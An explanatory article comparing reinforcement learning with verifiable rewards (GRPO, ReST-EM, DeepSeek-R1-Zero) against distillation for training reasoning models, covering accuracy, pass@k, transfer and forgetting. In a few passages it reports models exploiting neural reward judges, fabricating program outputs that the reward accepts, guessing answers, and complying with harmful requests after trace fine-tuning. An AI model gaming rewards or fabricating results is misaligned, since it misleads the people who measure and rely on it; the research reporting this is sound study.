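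Singh and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran several rounds with the larger PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between sampling something hidden and refitting a model to the samples. With rewards of 1 and 0, each round solves

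$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^t}}\big[\, r(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The samples $y$ come from the previous round's model, $\pi_{\theta^t}$, which stays fixed during training. A developer can therefore generate them all in one large batch, which takes less compute than sampling again after every update.

The models improved more from their own solutions than from human-written ones. That comparison favoured the models' solutions, because MATH has only one human solution per problem. The researchers therefore trained PaLM 2-L on one solution, either human-written or its own, to each of the roughly 5,000 problems it had solved at least once. Its own solutions still gave the better result. The researchers suggest this is because the model's own solutions were more familiar to it. But the model could already solve all of these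 problems, and these are the ones where human solutions have the least to add. The comparison excludes the other 2,500 or so problems, for which the model had no solution of its own. The smaller PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own.

Additional rounds of training helped on MATH but not on the coding problems. On MATH, the model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. On the coding problems, the second round lowered the test score while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, probably because the training set was small. The biggest improvements came on problems that the original model had solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

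### GRPO step by step

RLVR also trains on the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards, and it keeps sampling new attempts as the model changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm used for RLVR, compares each reward with a baseline predicted by a second network, called a value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem as the baseline. Leaving out the value model saves a lot of memory, as Lambert points out, but GRPO usually needs many more samples per problem.

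One update works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at one problem from the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Check each final answer and give the attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation to get the advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the average over the group of

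$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and changes as the model moves away from the one that wrote the attempts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding the model for making a successful attempt more likely once that attempt's probability has risen by 20%, and for making a failed attempt less likely once its probability has dropped by 20%. Implementations often compute the ratio for each token separately. The last term keeps the model close to a reference model. For reasoning tasks, developers often set its weight $\beta$ very low or to zero.

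Suppose two out of eight attempts at a problem are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two successes together have a weight of 3.46, and the six failures together have a weight of −3.46. Other groups of eight give different advantages:

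| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure in the other direction. (When all eight rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and programs set the advantage to zero.)

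In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO training on GSM8K and MATH questions improved a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in the algorithm. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. In groups of eight attempts, for example, a problem solved once gets 66% as much total weight as a problem solved four times, but without the division it would get only 44%. The original formula also divides by the number of tokens in each attempt, which causes the second bias. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens gets, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Liu and colleagues removed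 both divisions, which stopped this growth without reducing accuracy.

### What failed attempts teach

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems using only its right attempts, only its wrong attempts, or both, to test what each kind contributes. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right.

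| Attempts used for training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on mistakes did about as well on single attempts as training on everything, and unlike training only on successes, it did not make the model's attempts less varied. The drop on MATH from 96.9% to 91.2% is stronger evidence than the AIME results at 256 attempts, where one problem is worth 3.3 points and lucky guesses are likely.

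This happens because of how each update moves probability between tokens. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the model gives a wrong move a probability of 50%, a right move A 30%, and another right move B 20%. The model computes these probabilities from internal scores, which the update changes. If an attempt makes the wrong move and fails, the three scores change in the proportions −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, so both right moves gain. If an attempt makes move A and succeeds, the changes are −0.15 for the wrong move, +0.21 for A and −0.06 for B, so B becomes less likely even though it is also right.

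Filtering methods such as ReST-EM train only on successful solutions, but this does not always reduce pass@k. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L fine-tuned with ReST-EM had a higher pass@k than the original model at every $k$ they tested. Restarting from the original model each round and keeping several solutions per problem may have helped, though nobody has isolated the effects of these choices.

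Penalizing mistakes works only if the right move is already among the likely alternatives. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on three models, and the result depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when trained on only successes or only failures, though less than with both. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 got worse with either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on successes. When trained only on failures, it eventually wrote garbled text, because each penalty moved probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best. Both studies therefore support using all the attempts but giving successes less weight, though they differ on how much less.

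### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of learning without written solutions is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It used a short template to ask the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, checked by a fixed rule or, for code, by running the program the model wrote. The other half was for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

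Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different problems. The share of single attempts that were right on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote among attempts raised it to 86.7%. (Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%.)

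The answers grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The longer answers contained more checking and more attempts at other approaches. Some of the growth may also come from GRPO's averaging, which Liu and colleagues found reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, but this cannot explain the higher accuracy.

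The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The base model had learned both languages, and the reward did not depend on which one it used. When DeepSeek later rewarded a model for keeping to one language, accuracy dropped slightly.

DeepSeek left out human traces because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. It also argued that a model trained to copy people can do no better than their examples. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can become a strong reasoner without fine-tuning on traces. Showing that human traces would have held the model back would require a second run in which the same base model was first fine-tuned on them.

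### Reflective phrases in the base model

An intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted an algebra solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that had developed by itself during training. But DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed checking its work when Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH problems. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often than the base model, but its answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

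In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models to find out where it comes from. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever wrote the word, it stayed nearly absent, although the median gain in accuracy over the 18 runs was 42.9 points on MATH problems. One trained model wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens, and other phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. In the open model OLMo-3, "wait" first became common when developers added reasoning traces to a late stage of pretraining, and reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens.

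Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model repeat a phrase it already uses more often, but it rarely introduces a new one, and a model can become much more accurate without using the phrase. Counting words cannot show whether models that don't use it still check their work in some less visible way.

Some of the gains in accuracy also come partly from format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, but 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. A training run that starts from 0.0% can gain a lot just by recovering the accuracy lost to the template. Kou and colleagues' largest gain, from 10.8% to 91.4%, started from a template with which the base model did badly. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, however, R1-Zero's template made the model more likely to answer at all.

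### When no attempt succeeds

GRPO can only strengthen a solution that the model has sampled. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

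If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts contains a correct one slightly less than half the time, and that attempt then gets a very large advantage. More attempts don't help if the success rate is zero. Testing can't easily distinguish a low rate from zero, because a model that solves a problem 4.6% of the time will still fail all 64 attempts one time in twenty.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that continued for 156 steps without a single reward, and advises stopping a run if its first few steps produce no group with both right and wrong answers. Many developers avoid groups whose answers are all right or all wrong by choosing problems according to how often the model solves them, as the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes. But this method leaves out the hardest problems, which may be the ones the developer cares about most.

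Adding easier problems can bring the hard ones within reach. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a centre, and the model must find the path to a given point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, even after training with ordinary reinforcement learning or any of three methods designed for rare rewards. Two of the three methods score a step by whether it makes later attempts more likely to succeed, which gives no information when every later attempt fails. When the researchers used a stronger model to make those later attempts, the scores did give information, but the text of the model being trained degenerated into repetition.

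Mixing in an equal number of puzzles with five paths of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these smaller puzzles solved about 65% of the large ones. Other easy puzzles did not help. With two paths of five points, the model learned to try two paths and then answer. When the puzzles had five paths of two points, it learned to look up one connection and never needed to go back. An easier problem seems to help only if it requires the same procedure as the hard one.

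A developer without a suitable easier problem can change the form of the hard one. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and offered it four possible answers. Once the model was right at least half the time, they gave it ten options, then the answer with some digits hidden, and finally the original question. The method requires the correct answer but not a written solution. On six tests, it beat the next best method by an average of 4.7 points with a Qwen model and 3.2 points with a Llama model.

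The multiple-choice stage rewards a lot of guessing. In an early test, accuracy with four options was 33.8%, and guessing alone would give 25%. If the model guessed at random whenever it could not solve a problem, about two thirds of its right answers were luck, and the reasoning before them still counted as a success. Guessing is less likely to work in the stages with hidden digits and no options. In a separate comparison, the model solved 18.9% of the original problems after fine-tuning on solutions to the hidden-digit version, compared with 11.1% for the four-option version. It may have solved some of these problems from memory, since the training included their answers.

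Programming problems allow partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) at first rewarded a program for the share of tests it passed. Training with this reward alone soon levelled off, but it made full successes possible. The next stage rewarded only programs that passed every test, and pass@k rose to nearly 100% on a family of tasks that the original model had never solved. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) generates simpler subproblems instead. With one subproblem per problem, a model's accuracy on 98 problems that it had never solved rose from 0% to 46.9%. But the subproblems draw on solutions to the original problems, so this is close to giving hints from an expert's trace.

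Longer training gives rare successes more chances to appear, but it can stop improving the model. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model whose progress had stalled. With 16 attempts per problem, over about 134 hours, the scores rose slightly and then fell. With 512 attempts, they kept improving and after 98 hours were higher than the other run's final scores. Based on the table, this is probably because a problem with a 1% success rate usually gives no signal in 16 attempts but almost always gives one in 512.

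A model that tries unusual approaches while learning to be correct also earns less reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) therefore uses a separate model to explore and pass useful traces to the main one. The explorer can safely fail often, but the main model then learns partly from traces it did not write, which may again contain steps it cannot take by itself.

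## Comparing the results: accuracy, transfer and forgetting

Published comparisons disagree on whether training on a teacher's traces or on a model's own attempts produces the better model, partly because few of the comparisons are fair. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same base model, use the same problems, and spend the same compute. Most studies meet the first condition and some meet the second, but none of those below clearly meets the third. Equal compute is hard even to define, because distillation takes little compute only if the teacher's training isn't counted.

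### Accuracy

DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. To test whether a smaller model could do as well by itself, DeepSeek also trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for single attempts.

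| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on all four tests, leading by 25.6 points on AIME but only 2.7 on MATH-500. DeepSeek did not use the same problems or amount of compute to train the two models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a much smaller difference at Mistral, whose 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after distillation and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone.

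*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It compared the methods on eight base models, using the same questions for both. For distillation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, itself trained by reinforcement learning, wrote one solution to each question, and the student trained on each solution once. The smallest student had a smaller teacher. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of competition problems.

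| Base model | No training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% |

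Reinforcement learning outperformed distillation in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before either kind of training, this model often answers by writing a short Python program and making up the program's output, since it cannot run code. Reinforcement learning rewards this behavior when the made-up output happens to be right. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no such code.

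The two studies differ most in the teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters and was far more capable than any of its students, whereas a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could teach less to a 7-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek's students also trained on many more examples. The choice of test matters too, because even DeepSeek's results show only a small gap on problems like those in MATH-500, and Javaheri and colleagues did not test on AIME.

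They tried stronger teachers, but every test cut answers off at 2,048 tokens. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.2% on MATH500 instead of 75.4%, while its score on the easier GSM8K fell only from 89.0% to 83.5%. Cutting off long answers would produce this pattern, and R1 averages 8,793 tokens on recent contest problems. Rejection sampling of the teacher's solutions added less than a point to the scores of two students, but a third student's score fell from 61.1% to 42.9%, a drop they do not explain.

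Javaheri and colleagues compared released 32-billion-parameter models that had been trained on different data. DAPO, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6%, DeepSeek's distilled model 91.4%, and a second reinforcement learning model 85.1%. Which method scored higher therefore depends on which reinforcement learning model one picks.

Which method works better also depends on how strong the student model is. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained four models that read both images and text, drawing the data for both methods from the same source. SFT beat GRPO by 1.6 to 2 points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 points on the strongest. SFT on 2,000 examples also did about as well as reinforcement learning on 20,000. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in text models. The model with 1 billion parameters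 scored 49.18 with SFT and 32.61 with reinforcement learning, while the one with 8 billion scored 72.72 with SFT and 79.72 with reinforcement learning.

Weak models seldom answer correctly, so they seldom receive a reward. DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Javaheri and colleagues may have avoided this problem by giving their weaker student models easier questions.

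| Comparison | Same base model? | Same problems? | Same compute? | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B | yes | no | no | distillation, clearly |
| Javaheri and colleagues, up to 8B | yes | yes | no | reinforcement learning, usually narrowly |
| Javaheri and colleagues, 32B | yes | no | no | depends on the model chosen |
| Yu and colleagues | yes | same source | no | SFT for weaker models, reinforcement learning for the strongest |
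| *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* | yes | not stated | not stated | SFT at 1B, reinforcement learning at 3B and 8B |

Distillation seems to clearly outperform reinforcement learning when the teacher is much stronger than the student and supplies a large number of long traces, and its advantage is largest on hard problems. When the teacher is only a little stronger, reinforcement learning does slightly better, provided the student can already solve some of the problems.

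### The range of problems a model can solve

A model can become more accurate while the number of problems it can solve at all shrinks. Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaged over both problems, it comes to:

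| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, yet the base model overtakes it by the eighth. In practice, nobody knows $p$, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of these:

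$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct attempt out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared each trained model with the model it started from. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 other problems and on MATH500.

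| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The drop came mostly with longer training. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. All six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three beat it very slightly on the other problems.

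Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Another version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. Models can guess AIME answers, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. They also tested programming problems, where guessing rarely works. In one batch, the trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its starting model had also solved. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find but teaches it no new ones.

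By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. It had a much stronger teacher and different training data, but Javaheri and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used the same questions for both methods. Their models were more accurate on single attempts after reinforcement learning but had higher pass@k at large $k$ after distillation.

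Their tentative explanation is that the two methods penalise different things. On average, SFT on a teacher's samples minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)},$$

which becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. If the teacher uses algebra half the time and geometry half the time, the student has to learn both. In RLVR, a model that always uses algebra earns just as much as one that uses both, so nothing stops it from losing geometry. But a student that tries to cover everything its teacher does will also put some probability on wrong answers, which may explain its lower accuracy.

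### The dispute over new ability

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a reply to Yue and colleagues from the developers of ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs. They argue that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon, and that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough training does find solutions outside its original range.

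Other experiments support the claim about unfamiliar tasks. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model on AIME mathematics problems after 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the trained models solved a wider range of Zebra puzzles than their base models. These puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining data. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems add little to average accuracy but do the most to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

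Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, give a reason why long training might matter. They follow the internal score $z_v$ that sets the probability of each possible token $v$. If the baseline is the model's average reward $\bar r$, their formula for the expected change in one update simplifies to

$$\Delta z_v \propto \pi(v)\,(r_v - \bar r),$$

where $r_v$ is the average reward of attempts that choose $v$. The factor $\pi(v)$ appears because the model learns about a token only when it samples it. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways:

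| First move | Success rate | Early probability | Early change in score | Late probability | Late change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong idea | 10% | 50% | −0.13 | 1% | −0.005 |
| Familiar method | 60% | 49% | +0.12 | 98% | +0.002 |
| Rare but better method | 90% | 1% | +0.005 | 1% | +0.003 |

At first, the familiar method gets a push more than twenty times as large as the better one gets. Once the model uses the familiar method almost always, that method's success rate is close to the average and its push nearly disappears, so the better method starts to catch up. A run that stops early would show only the model narrowing to the familiar method. But the better method must stay likely enough during the first stage for the model to keep sampling it, and a very rare method may not.

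Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, doubt that a fall in pass@256 is good evidence against new ability. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that score, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH dataset, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

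Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This training can only penalise wrong answers, so the result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that learning from mistakes preserves variety.

Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems through ordinary training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time.

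Studies of what changes inside the network also disagree. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of its reinforcement learning. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage. Pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they interpret as better use of old knowledge because the model could solve nearly every problem at the start. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.

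RLVR seems able to teach a model to solve some new problems, such as the programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*, which the original model had never solved. But there is good evidence that most of the gain on ordinary mathematics problems comes from solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably.

### Fewer solutions or more

Pass@k does not measure how many different ways a model can solve a problem. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared whole solutions and individual steps from four kinds of model: base models, models after reinforcement learning, models after SFT on R1's traces, and models after both. These were released models from different developers, so their base models roughly match, but their training problems and compute do not.

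Researchers sampled 256 solutions to each problem from AIME and a related contest, AMC, and measured how many short runs of characters each pair of solutions shared. They then grouped similar solutions and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of groups of wrong solutions. SFT increased the number of groups of right solutions but left many groups of wrong ones.

Some of this follows from accuracy alone, since a model with fewer wrong answers has fewer to group. Similarly, SFT could increase the number of groups of right solutions just by producing more right answers. Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of groups of right solutions, meaning fewer ways of solving the problems, even though it made right answers more common. This result is the most informative because greater accuracy alone doesn't explain it.

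To analyze the steps, the researchers split the solutions into sentences and grouped these into 2,000 clusters by meaning. Each cluster became a point in a network, with a link from one point to another if a sentence from the first cluster was followed by one from the second. They ranked the points by how often the solutions passed through them, how many links they had, and how often they lay on the shortest route between two other points. All three measures fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT made it about a third as steep. For example, if a base model's use of its steps halved every 50 ranks, it would halve about every 20 ranks after reinforcement learning and about every 150 after SFT.

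Reinforcement learning therefore concentrates a model's reasoning on a few kinds of step, while SFT spreads it over many. The length of R1's traces may account for part of the difference, because a longer solution can contain more kinds of sentence. A conference version of *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* adds programming problems and reports the same pattern.

### Transfer to other tasks

Training a model on mathematics may not make it better at programming. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic tasks and summed up the result as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Huan and colleagues then trained models on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning also improved performance on other tasks, including ones that need little reasoning, where SFT made models worse.

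In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces and that Huan and colleagues trained only briefly. Studies also differed in their base models and the quality of their data, so imitation itself may not have caused the poor results. To test this, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from a larger Qwen model, keeping only traces with correct answers.

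After one pass through the training data, Ren and colleagues saw the pattern that Huan and colleagues had reported. The student model was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little in code and science and had got worse at following instructions. When they continued to eight passes, scores on most tests outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and rose above the base model's. They call this curve dip-and-recovery.

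Answer length helps explain the dip. Answers became much longer early in training and then gradually shorter, and scores were usually lowest when answers were longest. Early on, the student had learned to explore but kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later it checked its work more and explored less. A short run can therefore end when the student already writes long answers like its teacher's but has not yet learned to use the length well.

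The table compares three training schedules, each with 640 updates. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
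| 20,480 examples, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The two middle rows used about the same compute, but eight passes over a small set worked much better than one pass over a large set. The last schedule did best, but it used about eight times the compute because its batches were eight times as large. When training ran for 16 passes at a constant high learning rate, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

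Transfer also required good traces. Training on the short solutions in NuminaMath cut the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. But long traces for the number puzzle Countdown, which contained no code or science, raised it to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. The model probably carried over the habit of trying an idea, checking it and going back. The base model had to be capable as well. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained only two points in code from the same mathematics traces, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without becoming much better at reasoning.

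All these comparisons are between versions of SFT, so they show that imitation can transfer but not that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning. They also suggest that the students Javaheri and colleagues distilled might have done better with more than one pass over the training data. Javaheri and colleagues tried more passes with only one student, which gained little, but it had just 0.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to benefit.

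Yu and colleagues compared the methods directly by training a model on problems with images and testing it on text-only problems. SFT transferred better than GRPO. The SFT traces came from models in the same family as the student, and transfer could be much worse when the traces were very unlike the student's own writing.

Reinforcement learning may have an advantage when a new problem combines familiar operations in a new way. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, studied this with made-up operations on strings of letters. Models that practised combinations of operations with reinforcement learning could carry out each operation separately and solve combinations they had never seen. A model can't tell from a fixed set of solutions which parts of each one matter. When it makes its own attempts, it includes a useful step in some and omits it in others,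 so it can learn from the difference in rewards that the step helps.

For example, suppose a model includes a step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time with the step and 20% without it. Its overall success rate is 24%, and 25% of its successful attempts contain the step, so training on those attempts makes the step more common.

### Forgetting

The dip in instruction following that Ren and colleagues observed is a form of forgetting, and it reversed in their study, but the damage to safety did not. After SFT on long traces, models complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning in the trace that the request was "for educational purposes". The harm was much smaller when the researchers removed the traces and kept only the final worked solutions.

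*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, two papers from 2025, attribute the better retention of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data. A model that trains on its own text stays closer to the model it was before, and so has less reason to lose other skills. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let $p$ be the success rate of the original model $\pi$ on a problem, and let $q$ be any new model that always gets it right. Then

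$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big) + \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only if the new model writes the original model's correct solutions in their original proportions. Keeping those solutions and dropping the rest is therefore the smallest change that makes the model always right. If the original model is right 25% of the time, the distance is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the model learned to write one reference solution that it originally had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, the distance would be about 13.8.

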